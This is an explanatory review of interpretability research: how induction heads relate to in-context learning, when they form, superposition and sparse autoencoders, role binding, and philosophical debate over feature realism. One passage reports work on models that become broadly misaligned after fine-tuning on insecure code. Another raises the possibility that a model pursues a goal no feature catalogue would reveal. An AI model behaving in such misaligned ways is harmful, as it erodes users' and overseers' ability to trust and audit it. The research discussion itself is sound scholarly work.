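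Another head handled a made-up pattern. Each line of the prompt contained two words and a label: 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. When the model had to supply a label, about 65 per cent of this head's attention went to earlier lines of the same type. For "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", even though both contain the word "bird".

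The known circuit could produce this behaviour if its keys and queries contained abstract features instead of exact tokens. If earlier layers represent an English word and its French translation in similar directions, a head that matches one will also match the other. But Olsson and colleagues could not trace these heads' circuits, and they chose a few striking examples from the model's 1,600 heads. The examples show that induction heads can do more than copy, but they don't show how much of the model's in-context learning these heads account for.

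Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence for two claims: that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, and that they account for most of it. The table gives their overall grades.

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

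The grades for small models seem fair. "Medium" is generous for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. The evidence is mainly timing, measured with few saved copies of each model, and the similarity between the curves for small and large models. Olsson and colleagues give a plausible reason that similarity could be misleading. Large models have many more heads, and so have room for other circuits that combine heads across layers. If those circuits also form during the phase change, they could together contribute more than induction heads do, and the curves would look the same.

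Ablations on large models could distinguish these possibilities, but Olsson and colleagues ran none on their full-scale models. A larger model has more heads to remove and takes longer to run each time. They estimate that the computation needed for a full set of ablations grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model ten times as large needs about 21 times as much.

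## How the induction-head predictions have fared

Olsson and colleagues ran ablations only on small models, but other researchers have since run them on larger ones. They have also tried to predict when induction heads form, and to improve models by making these heads more likely to form.

### Function vectors

The prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya:" doesn't contain the right answer, "Nairobi", so a head that copies earlier tokens can't supply it. The model has to work out the task from the examples and apply it to Kenya. Todd et al. and Hendel et al. separately found that certain attention heads carry a compact representation of such a task, called a function vector. If we add this vector to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples, the model often performs the task. Earlier work usually averaged the vector over many prompts, but *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026)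 extracts one from a single prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored heads for induction by their attention on repeated random tokens. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with the correct answers, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. If it rose from 5 to 12 per cent, the head scored 0.07 on that prompt.

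Few of the heads in the top 2 per cent by induction score were also in the top 2 per cent by function-vector score. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the rest they overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent. But the scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

Because of this correlation, removing induction heads can also remove function-vector heads. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads, so a function-vector head at the 93rd percentile for induction ranks about 72nd. Removing the top 10 per cent of induction heads, or 102 heads, would remove that head too, and its loss might be what caused the effect. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations of each type of head while sparing the top 2 per cent of the other type.

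The models were tested on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially, even when the induction heads were spared. Removing induction heads also reduced accuracy, but when the function-vector heads were spared, it did about as little damage as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally. If in-context learning means learning a task from examples, this is strong evidence against the claim that induction heads account for most of it in large models.

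The comparison favours function-vector heads in one way, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot answers but chose induction heads only for where they attend. Using different tasks to choose the heads and to test them reduces this bias but does not remove it. Leaving the top function-vector heads intact also protects any induction head that is especially useful for few-shot tasks. The head that Olsson and colleagues saw matching months with months and fruit with fruit might be one of these. The result shows that heads that merely copy contribute little to few-shot accuracy, but it leaves open whether some function-vector heads work by a more abstract kind of induction.

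### Why the two measures disagree

Yin and Steinhardt found the opposite ranking when they used Olsson and colleagues' measure, the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this drop more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models got larger. The original claim is therefore better supported on its own measure, but the comparison doesn't show that induction heads account for most of the drop.

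One reason for the disagreement is that ordinary text repeats names and phrases, which copying can predict, while few-shot tasks often need an answer that isn't in the prompt. Another is that the measure subtracts the loss at the 500th token from the loss at the 50th, so it misses damage that is equal at both. If removing one group of heads raises the loss by 0.3 nats at both positions, the measure doesn't change. If removing another group raises the loss by 0.1 nats at the 50th token and 0.2 at the 500th, the measure falls by 0.1, although the damage is smaller.

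Kapl, Maile and colleagues found a pattern much like this in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026). They compared three models based on the same 3-billion-parameter design and trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers. The grown model started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated its middle four until it had 36. The looped model ran one block of eight layers twice, so it had 28 distinct layers but an effective depth of 36.

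The team repeated the ablations that spare heads of the other type. When they removed 9 per cent of heads, the harm from losing function-vector heads largely levelled off after the early tokens, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing through the text. Induction heads eventually became more important for predicting later tokens in the grown and looped models, but function-vector heads remained more important in the ordinary model. For few-shot tasks, function-vector heads mattered more in all three models.

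How much a model relies on induction heads therefore seems to depend on how it was built. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers, because duplicating a layer also duplicates its heads. But the team trained each design only once, so some of the difference between the models may be due to chance.

Kapl and colleagues also tracked few-shot scores and the drop in loss between early and late tokens over training. Few-shot scores rose, but the drop in loss shrank because the models improved faster on early tokens. The drop in loss is therefore a poor substitute for directly testing how well a model learns from examples.

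### Induction as a stepping stone

Induction heads might still matter for few-shot learning if models need them to develop function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had scored highly for induction earlier in training, but no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the more complex one.

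Another possibility is that these heads do both jobs, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. If so, function-vector heads with low induction scores should matter less, but removing them still did substantial damage. The stepping-stone conjecture also doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never scored highly for induction during training.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) tested the connection by excluding from the training loss any token that an induction circuit could have predicted, which removes much of the incentive to copy. The resulting models copied far less and did not go through the usual phase change, but they could still learn few-shot tasks whose answers weren't in the prompt. This is better evidence than timing because the experiment changed the suspected cause. It counts heavily against the idea that in-context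 learning in general begins at the phase change. It doesn't completely rule out the stepping-stone conjecture, because the method reduced copying without eliminating it.

### When the heads form

Aoyama and colleagues tried to predict when induction heads form from a model's training settings. Their formula for the number of updates to the weights before the heads emerge is

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

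where B is the batch size (the number of sequences in each update) and C is the context length in tokens. To date the emergence, they tracked the strongest head's attention to the right token in repeated random sequences. They fitted three straight segments to this curve and took the first bend.

For a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts that induction heads will emerge after e^13.26/(16^0.37 × 1,024^0.62) updates, or about 2,800. Each update uses 16 × 1,024 tokens, so this takes about 46 million tokens. In three training runs with these settings, the heads emerged after about 3,200 updates on average. According to the formula, doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23 per cent but raises the number of tokens by 55 per cent. Doubling the context length cuts updates by 35 per cent and raises tokens by 30 per cent.

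The correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens is less impressive than it looks, because Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to all 35 models in the comparison. The number of tokens is also, by definition, the number of updates (U) times batch size (B) times context length (C), so B and C enter both the predicted and the observed numbers. B and C varied so widely across the models that predicting the same number of updates for every model would also have produced a strong correlation.

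In a separate check, the team did hold out some of the data. They fitted the formula to 28 models, predicted the number of updates for the other seven, and repeated this until every model had been held out once. The predictions explained between 77 and 93 per cent of the variance. This is a real success, but most of the held-out models had settings within the range used for fitting, so it is stronger evidence that the formula works within that range than outside it.

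Model size had no detectable effect across models ranging from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The margin of error was fairly wide, though, and a model ten times as large could need anywhere from 26 per cent fewer updates to 33 per cent more.

The exponents of 0.37 and 0.62 came entirely from fitting, and nothing in the two-head circuit implies them. They also depend on the definition of emergence. Defining it by the model's accuracy at completing repeated sequences, instead of by a head's attention, changed the exponents to 0.59 and 0.80.

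*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives a formation time from the training dynamics of a simplified two-layer model that learns to recall labels. When only the three quantities that make up the induction head are trained, this time grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context should therefore make the heads take four times as long to form, but in the fitted formula it makes them form sooner.

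Both results can be right. The simplified model learns only from its answer at the end of each sequence, so a longer context adds distractors without giving it more to learn from. In ordinary text, a longer context also brings more tokens per update and more repeated phrases. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that these benefits level off while searching among distractors keeps getting harder. In one series of models, they saw signs that induction heads emerged later at the longest contexts, where their formula may fail.

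### What the training text must contain

An induction head is useful only if text repeats itself in a predictable way, so whether one forms should depend on the training data. Aoyama and colleagues found that no induction heads formed in models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, where almost no passage contained a repeated pair of tokens.

They then distinguished two properties of repetition, frequency and reliability. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the passage. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of the four, A and E, are followed by the same token as the first time, so the reliability is 0.5.

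The team trained 60 small models on artificial text with different combinations of frequency and reliability. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.5, but not with a frequency of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.1. Both texts have the same share of repeated pairs, 5 per cent, so the amount of repetition can't explain the difference. The mechanism explains it, because at a reliability of 0.1 a head that copies the previous successor is wrong nine times out of ten. The mechanism doesn't predict exactly where the boundary lies, so the team found it by fitting another curve.

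### Training for more induction

If induction heads drive in-context learning, encouraging them to form during training might improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by mixing snippets into the training text, each a string of 20 random tokens followed by a copy of itself. At the start of training, an average of half the natural passages had a snippet before them, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Other models got snippets with the copy reversed, or a mixture of both kinds. All models of a given size were trained with the same amount of computation.

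The snippets made almost no difference on standard few-shot benchmarks. At a billion parameters, for example, the best model trained with snippets scored 24.3 and the model trained only on natural text scored 24.2. On 19 simpler tasks of the kind used to study function vectors, models trained with and without snippets performed similarly at the two smaller sizes, but at a billion parameters the natural-text model was clearly better.

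The table compares models trained on natural text with models whose training data included forward copies. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The last two columns show how much accuracy on the 19 tasks fell, relative to the intact model, when Sabry and Belz removed the strongest induction heads in each layer.

| Parameters | Perplexity, natural text | Perplexity, with copies | Fall in accuracy, natural text | Fall in accuracy, with copies |
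|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 21.8 | 25.8 | 22.6% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 billion | 16.0 | 17.9 | 14.6% | 10.3% |
| 1 billion | 14.1 | 14.9 | 19.5% | 14.5% |

The natural-text models predicted ordinary text better and depended more on their induction heads. The snippets may have created several heads that could replace one another, so removing the strongest one had less effect. However, the ablation figures are noisy. In the smallest natural-text model, removing random heads raised accuracy by 17 per cent.

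These falls don't contradict Yin and Steinhardt's finding that removing induction heads from large models does little harm. Sabry and Belz did not exclude function-vector heads from removal, and Yin and Steinhardt also saw larger falls when they didn't exclude them.

The experiment is a weaker test at a billion parameters than at the two smaller sizes. At the smaller sizes, the snippets led to slightly more induction heads, and these appeared in earlier layers. At the largest size, the natural-text model had stronger early peaks and 12 heads with positive induction scores, compared with 6 in the model that saw forward copies. The snippets therefore failed to increase the number of induction heads, whose benefits the experiment was meant to test. They also replaced some natural text, which could explain part of the worse perplexity.

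Predicting an improvement assumes that a shortage of induction limits few-shot learning. Natural text may already contain enough repetition to produce all the induction heads a model can use, so even a clean failure would not show that induction heads are useless. Aoyama and colleagues similarly found that earlier emergence helped only up to a point. With the context fixed, raising the batch size from 4 to 64 made induction heads form earlier and lowered the final loss. Raising it further increased the final loss, probably because the models got too few updates from the same amount of text.

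### Copying in larger models

The most direct prediction from the circuit is that removing a model's induction heads should make it worse at continuing repeated sequences. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested this in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They showed each model 500 common words in random order, followed by one word from the middle of the list, and averaged the results over 5,000 orderings. Most of the models favoured the word that had followed it in the list, though Llama barely did.

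Removing induction heads greatly weakened this preference. In the version of Qwen trained to follow instructions, the next word had a probability of 0.42 per cent with one induction head removed and 0.02 per cent with 100 removed. Removing random heads usually raised the probability. Induction heads also mattered more than random heads when Llama and Qwen had to learn from examples to repeat lists of 14 letters, though the answer to this few-shot task is in the prompt. Meehl would give the prediction only moderate credit, because researchers had picked out these heads by their attention to repeated sequences.

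In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) used sequences that simple copying can't predict. For example, a sequence might contain many copies of the chunks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a" in shuffled order. The token after "c" is "a" in the second chunk and "b" in the third, so the model has to know which chunk it is in. Removing all the induction heads reduced Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance, and severely damaged the performance of one with 3 billion. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

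Some induction heads in later layers had learned to attend to successors from the right kind of chunk. In one model, the team removed a previous-token head just before such an induction head. In the simplest version of the circuit, this should have greatly weakened the induction head's attention to successors in general. The head still attended to successors, but it barely distinguished those in the right kind of chunk from the rest. The previous-token head seems to pass on more context than in the original account, and other heads may supply the identity of the previous token. The result covers only one pair of heads, but it shows how the circuit could support more than literal copying.

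Predictions from the mechanism itself have done well. Induction heads form only where text repeats reliably, and removing them makes models worse at continuing repeated sequences. The formula for when the heads form is a curve fit that passed a limited test on held-out models. The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning has failed for few-shot tasks in models above a billion parameters and remains unproven for predicting later tokens. Training models to copy more has not made them better at learning from examples.

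## How far the principles unify different cases

The mechanism behind the induction-head predictions needs only one of the four general claims, that layers add their outputs to a shared stream. This lets the previous-token head pass a copy of each token to the induction head. Elhage and colleagues derived this circuit in their 2021 paper by multiplying the heads' matrices together, without assuming that the stream holds more features than it has dimensions and without using a sparse autoencoder. The predictions would have been about as likely to succeed if superposition were false, so their success is little evidence for superposition or dictionaries. It is some evidence for linear representation, since an induction head can match the copied token only if a linear map can read it from the stream.

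### How the claims depend on one another

The other claims form a chain, in which each step needs the one before it and something extra.

| Step | Kind of step | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| If features are directions and outnumber the dimensions, some directions overlap | Deduction | Either premise could be false, and nobody can count a language model's features independently |
| If few features are active at once, the network can still tell them apart | Theorem, for suitable directions | Real features may not be sparse enough, or training may not find suitable directions |
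| A sparse dictionary trained on the activations recovers the features | Hope | Features may be curved, or the training objective may favour something else |
| Because layers add their outputs, researchers can trace recovered features between layers | Deduction for direct paths, hope for the rest | Attention patterns, MLP layers and whatever the dictionary missed |

The chain doesn't follow from linear representation alone. Shi and colleagues point out that a layer can represent features linearly even if it has no more features than dimensions and the features are all perpendicular.

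*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit argument for the third step. They gave a vision transformer pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The activations for the elephant and the ball roughly added up to the activation for the picture of both, although adding the pixels of two pictures gives only a blur. To explain this, they cite theorems showing that a network trained to classify its inputs recovers the underlying features up to a linear map. Compressed sensing should then allow a sparse code to separate the features.

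The two halves of this argument don't quite fit together. According to Shi and colleagues, the theorem about linear maps assumes the representation has as many dimensions as there are features, which rules out superposition. Compressed sensing normally starts from known directions, whereas an autoencoder has to learn them and can reconstruct activations well even with the wrong ones.

The fourth step works best where the dictionary leaves little out. Circuit tracers usually keep the dictionary's errors in the circuit as extra nodes, and in one study that Shi and colleagues describe, removing those nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. They also report a small test of whether tracing improves predictions, in which a language model had to pick out which of three to five similar latents would steer a prompt. A score of 0 meant a perfect ranking and 0.5 meant guessing.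 The model scored 0.46 when it was given the texts that activated each latent, and 0.38, which is still poor, when it was also told which later latents each one affected. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits are already sparse when described in terms of neurons, so tracing may not need dictionaries at all.

The earlier steps in the chain can hold if a later one fails, because a layer could use superposition even if no autoencoder ever found its features. A later step's success is only weak evidence for the earlier ones, because an autoencoder will also return plausible latents for a layer without superposition.

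### Argument patterns or a shared vocabulary

Kitcher's standard for unification is that a few stringent argument patterns yield many conclusions. Additivity supplies one such pattern, in which a researcher multiplies the matrix that one component writes with by the matrix that another reads with, and infers how the first can affect the second. The pattern is stringent because it can be applied only to actual weight matrices. It accounts for the "keep in bay" errors of one-layer models, the induction circuit, and the inhibition channel in GPT-2 small. These behaviours are quite different, so the pattern does unify them, but it covers only what passes between components.

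Explanations based on superposition also follow a pattern, in which researchers infer side effects from interference between overlapping features. They have explained harmful weights, adversarial examples and the effect of width on loss this way. Minegishi and colleagues recently applied the idea to models that start to misbehave generally after fine-tuning on insecure code. If training strengthens one feature, it should also strengthen harmful features that overlap with it. Shi and colleagues report that when Minegishi's team removed the half of a mixed training set closest to toxic features, misaligned answers from a small Gemma model fell from 87 to 57. Removing as many examples at random helped less, but filtering the data with a language model worked about as well as filtering by closeness to toxic features.

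This pattern is less strict because researchers define "feature" differently each time. In the scaling-law work the features were tokens, in the experiments on small classifiers they were output classes, and in studies of larger image models they were latents. A success with tokens is little evidence about latents, so part of the apparent unity comes from shared vocabulary.

Feature splitting has the opposite problem. Its best explanation is stringent, but it concerns autoencoders and doesn't explain much about the networks they are trained on. The explanation is that training favours whichever dictionary describes the data with the smallest sparsity penalty. The same reasoning explains absorption and an oddity in crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on two models at once to find what differs between them. Shi and colleagues describe a case where one way of calculating the sparsity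 penalty produced latents exclusive to one model and another way produced none.

A common formalism can also unify descriptions without adding predictions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) uses category theory, a general mathematics of structures and the maps between them, to describe both circuits and sparse autoencoders. Its theorems are about when a simplified causal model is faithful to a detailed one, and they don't imply that a network has any particular features.

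### Reach across architectures and domains

Any network with residual connections has an additive stream, whether its tokens stand for words, patches of an image or amino acids. InceptionV1 has no such stream, so researchers traced its circuits through the weights between neighbouring layers. In a linear recurrent network, the sum runs over time. The network multiplies its memory by a fixed matrix at each step and adds the new input, so its memory is a sum of past inputs, each multiplied by that matrix once for every step since it arrived. The memory of a gated network, such as a GRU, doesn't reduce to this simple sum because the gates depend on the input.

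The linear representation hypothesis has needed more revision. The elephant and pink ball examples suggest that it holds at least roughly in some vision models. But Shi and colleagues cite work by Fel and colleagues (2026) on three image models, in which small blocks of dimensions gave a shorter description of the activations than single directions did. The days of the week required the same change in language models, from single directions to small groups of dimensions. Small recurrent networks required a larger change because linear probes fail completely on their onion codes.

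The most interesting extension of superposition is also to recurrent networks. Sharma and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, trained networks to repeat each input after a delay. With d features and a delay of τ steps, the network must track d(τ + 1) combinations of a feature and its age, meaning the number of steps since it was input. With a two-dimensional memory, the solutions they analysed kept five features with no delay, in the familiar pentagon, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and one with longer delays. Until an input was due, the linear networks tended to rotate it through directions that the output's ReLU would set to zero. The principle still holds if we count ages as well as features, though only 8 to 54 per cent of the trained networks showed this geometry. Shi and colleagues found no large-scale test in recurrent language models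 such as Mamba.

Superposition may also be absent where a task doesn't need it. Another study in their survey examined a transformer that forecasts time series. It found that enlarging the dictionary changed performance by only 0.2 per cent on average, and that changing the most active latents hardly affected the forecast. The study concluded that the model could forecast competitively without superposition. It covered only one layer of one model, but a general principle has to allow for negative results like this.

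Of the field's methods, sparse autoencoders have been applied most widely. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) applies them to models trained on antibody sequences and gives superposition as the reason for needing them. Using them for that reason doesn't test whether superposition occurs in these models. Work by Shi and colleagues on two models of gene activity in single cells provides a better check, because the results can be compared with what biologists already know. Here too, the latents matched labels much more easily than they captured causes. Between 29 and 59 per cent of the latents matched entries in biological databases, but when the study used data from experiments that suppressed individual genes, only 3 of 48 transcription factors (proteins that switch other genes on or off) produced a specific response in the right latents.

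Feature splitting follows from the training objective of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, so it should appear wherever someone trains one on data with broad and narrow categories. Finding it in many networks is therefore not evidence that those networks organise their features alike.

### Who bit whom

None of the four claims explains how an activation records which word plays which role in a sentence. Suppose the vector for "dog" is (1, 2) and the vector for "man" is (3, 1). If we leave out the verb, "dog bites man" gives (1, 2) + (3, 1) = (4, 3), and so does "man bites dog". Adding vectors for "subject" and "object" doesn't help, because the two sentences still have the same sum. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

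One possible solution is the tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky introduced in the 1980s. In 2019, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues proposed that recurrent networks learn such representations without being designed to. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, adopt this hypothesis as a unifying account of language models. In this scheme, the words are fillers, and the positions they occupy are roles. Each role also has a vector, say (1, 1) for the subject and (1, −1) for the object. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every entry of one by every entry of the other:

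- "Dog" as subject gives a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2).
- "Man" as object gives a matrix with rows (3, −3) and (1, −1).

Their sum, with rows (4, −2) and (3, 1), represents "dog bites man". The same procedure gives "man bites dog" the rows (4, 2) and (3, −1), so the two sentences now have different matrices. To find the subject, we multiply the matrix by (0.5, 0.5), which has a dot product of 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. The result is (1, 2), or "dog", for the first sentence and (3, 1), or "man", for the second.

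In general, the hypothesis is that an activation is approximately

h = W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b,

where ⊗ is this multiplication, each f is a filler and each r its role. The matrix W turns the result into a vector of the right length. If every filler has the same role, the formula reduces to an ordinary sum of concept vectors, which is why Zhang and McCoy treat linear representation as a special case. Even the onion code fits, with the scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01 as its roles.

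The induction circuit contains a simple form of binding. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) consider a layer that adds A·t′ to the current token's vector t, where t′ is the previous token's vector and A is a fixed matrix. The matrix acts like a role, marking t′ as the previous token. A dictionary trained on such activations should contain two directions for each concept, v and Av. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. They speculate that echoes could explain why the best direction for detecting a concept is often a poor one for steering it.

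### What binding derives and what it predicts

Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula to small recurrent networks and to six models that process English sentences. They then used it to derive why four existing methods work. In the easiest case, analogies, the sequences 2 5 7 and 2 1 7 differ only in having 5 or 1 in second place, as do 3 5 0 and 3 1 0, so the difference between the two vectors should be the same in each pair. Linear probes work because finding a role's filler is a linear operation. A sparse autoencoder can have one latent for each filler-role pair, and autoencoders built directly from the formula explained 96 per cent of the variance on average, compared with 98 per cent for trained TopK ones. The formula also predicted almost perfectly the effects of replacing one sentence's activations with another's.

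This is impressive by Kitcher's standard, since one pattern yields all four results. But a defender of linear representation could also derive them by treating "dog as subject" and "dog as object" as two unrelated features. The vectors for unchanged pairs would cancel in the same way. Binding adds the constraint that the vectors for all the pairs must come from a much smaller set of fillers and roles.

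McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested a different prediction of that constraint in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They fitted the formula without showing it certain pairs, such as the letter C in third place, although the network itself had seen them. If each pair is a separate feature, its vector can't be inferred from the other pairs. For a sequence with three unseen pairs, the best strategy is then to guess among six possible orders, which succeeds 17 per cent of the time. The fitted formula did much better than guessing for almost every network, including seven language models with up to 27 billion parameters. It did not clearly do so for one type of small transformer and for arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b. The team also checked the method on artificial models, where it succeeded if the model bound fillers to roles and failed if the pairs were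 unrelated. Meehl would give this result considerably more credit than the four derivations.

Interventions support the same conclusion. In GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues subtracted the vector for "polite" describing the object and added the one for "polite" describing the subject. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model then responded as if the economists, not the tourists, were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, covering arithmetic, logic, code and language, the model gave the expected answer 90 per cent of the time.

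The account also leaves researchers to choose the roles. For networks that reverse lists, counting positions from the left fitted badly and counting from the right fitted well. More roles don't guarantee a better fit, since a scheme with 729 roles did worse than one with 21, but someone still has to propose a good scheme for each task. So far the tests use short lists and sentences or problems built from templates. The formula also covers a family of proposals called vector symbolic architectures, which bind vectors by some kind of multiplication and combine them by addition. A good fit doesn't show which one a network uses, or how its layers carry out the binding.

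### Composition and superposition

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes composition from superposition, which helps show where binding fits. A network uses composition when it represents a green square by activating "green" and "square" together. Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same space. Four neurons that are each on or off have 16 possible patterns. They can represent four features that combine freely (composition), which uses all 16 patterns, or 16 features that never occur together (superposition). If combinations are possible but rare, some patterns are left over, and the network can mix the two strategies. Sparsity plays this role in the toy models.

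Composition in this sense doesn't solve the binding problem, because a green square beside a red circle activates the same four features as a red square beside a green circle. Binding distinguishes the two scenes, but it multiplies the number of directions, since each concept needs one for every role it can fill. Wattenberg and Viégas therefore expect more interference as lists get longer. A network that binds many words to many roles would probably need superposition to fit all the directions.

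The two accounts therefore explain different things. Binding describes how the directions for "dog as subject" and "dog as object" are related, and superposition describes how many such directions can share a layer. Binding alone doesn't explain interference weights or the effect of width on loss. The experiments by Zhang and McCoy hardly test the two together, because their number sequences involve only 120 pairs of a symbol and a position in networks with 256 dimensions, and their sentences involve 159 pairs in language models with thousands of dimensions. Repeating the test of unseen pairs with more pairs than dimensions would show whether binding still holds when the directions have to overlap.

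## Theory, research programme or working heuristics: the main views

Researchers who accept the same experiments can still disagree about whether the general claims describe how networks work or are useful tools. If two feature dictionaries trained on the same model differ, someone who holds the first view has to explain why, while someone who holds the second can use whichever works better.

### Feature realism

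Feature realists think that a network computes with a definite set of features and that a good enough method would list them. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind called this view the strong feature hypothesis in a critical 2024 essay. Smith later wrote that it had been very influential although hardly anyone had stated it outright.

Smith first complained that the hypothesis was vague because researchers had treated separate assumptions as one. One is that every variable a network computes with is a direction. Another is monosemanticity, the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. Either could be true without the other. A program that repeats a step five times has to keep count, and a network might store such a count as a direction. But the count corresponds to nothing in the input or the output, so a list of texts that activate the direction would reveal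 very little. Conversely, a network might use only concepts that people understand but store them nonlinearly.

If both assumptions hold, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the network completely. Some researchers hoped to show that a model was safe by checking such a catalogue for dangerous features. Smith doubted that a longer catalogue would always bring more understanding, and cited a story by Borges. In it, a man with a perfect memory gives every number its own name and can't see that his list is the opposite of a number system.

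The best argument for realism is that it led to a successful prediction, as Smith acknowledges. The toy models were a reason to expect overlapping directions in real networks. If real networks have them, a sparse dictionary should recover meaningful directions from a language model, and it did. But the prediction didn't cover which directions would turn up. Gerasimov and colleagues also got some convincing descriptions of latents from a GPT-2 with random weights, so part of the success would probably have occurred even if realism were false.

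Realists can also say that a strong hypothesis is worth having because evidence can refute it, and Smith again agrees. The claim that every feature is a single direction rules out circular features and onion codes, so researchers learned something when they found them. Almost no finding could refute the weaker claim that networks have some kind of internal structure. But this defence works only if realists give up the hypothesis when the evidence goes against it, and Smith notes that a common response is to adopt a vaguer definition of "feature" instead.

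### The regress and tacit knowledge

Smith's second objection is that features may not explain what they seem to explain. If a model recognises Arabic by activating an "Arabic" feature, something still has to determine when that feature activates. It might respond to any token with Arabic letters, or also to grammar, and these would be very different mechanisms. In the later review, Smith asked, "how does the concept feature understand the concept?" Philosophers call this the homunculus problem. If we explain vision by a little person who watches a screen inside the head, we still have to explain how the little person sees.

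Smith now considers this objection fatal to any version of the hypothesis that includes monosemanticity, and thinks the essay should have said plainly that the hypothesis was wrong. "Fatal" seems too strong, because a regress is not a problem if every step is simpler than the one before. An Arabic feature can depend on letter detectors, and these can depend on token vectors, without any of them understanding anything. The objection does refute the view that a list of labelled features is a finished explanation, but researchers who trace what activates a feature and what it affects can accept the objection and continue their work.

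In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence. A label based on the texts that activated them most strongly would have been narrower. Smith concludes that a latent's meaning depends on how the network uses it, which can vary with context.

The third objection comes from Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A spreadsheet cell that contains a price represents it explicitly. A chess program that tries every sequence of moves to a certain depth will usually avoid leaving its queen undefended, but it represents this rule only tacitly, because it needs no variable that stands for it.

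Smith's main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. Suppose it prefers one move to another because of a search 200 moves deep. Some variable has to record the choice, but perhaps none records the reason. Similarly, bacteria behave as if they were trying to spread their genes, without representing that goal anywhere. A language model might also pursue a goal that corresponds to no direction in its activations, in which case a complete catalogue of its features would omit the goal.

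AlphaZero shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but it is weak evidence about language models. Its search is a separate procedure that runs the network many times, whereas a language model predicts each token in one pass through its layers. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. Tacit knowledge is also hard to demonstrate, because researchers who fail to find a variable may have looked for the wrong one, as they did with colour in Othello-GPT. To make a convincing case, they would need to find a mechanism that explains the whole behaviour and contains no such variable.

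### Explanations inside the network

One can be a realist about a network's mechanisms without believing that its features are directions. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They call its idealised form the ur-explanation. It describes how the network gets from inputs to outputs in terms of structures the network has learned.

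Their standard for success is explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to a model, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the model's own. This is stricter than requiring the same outputs. Suppose a network computes x² − y². It might square both numbers and subtract, or it might multiply x + y by x − y. For x = 5 and y = 3, the first method gives 25 − 9 = 16 and the second gives 8 × 2 = 16. The outputs always agree, so we have to check the intermediate values to tell which method the network uses. If it uses the second, changing the 8 to a 10 inside the network will change the output to 20.

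Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for causal, falsifiable explanations that concern real things inside the model. This is an attractive account of circuit tracing because it explains why a convincing story about a network's behaviour can still be false.

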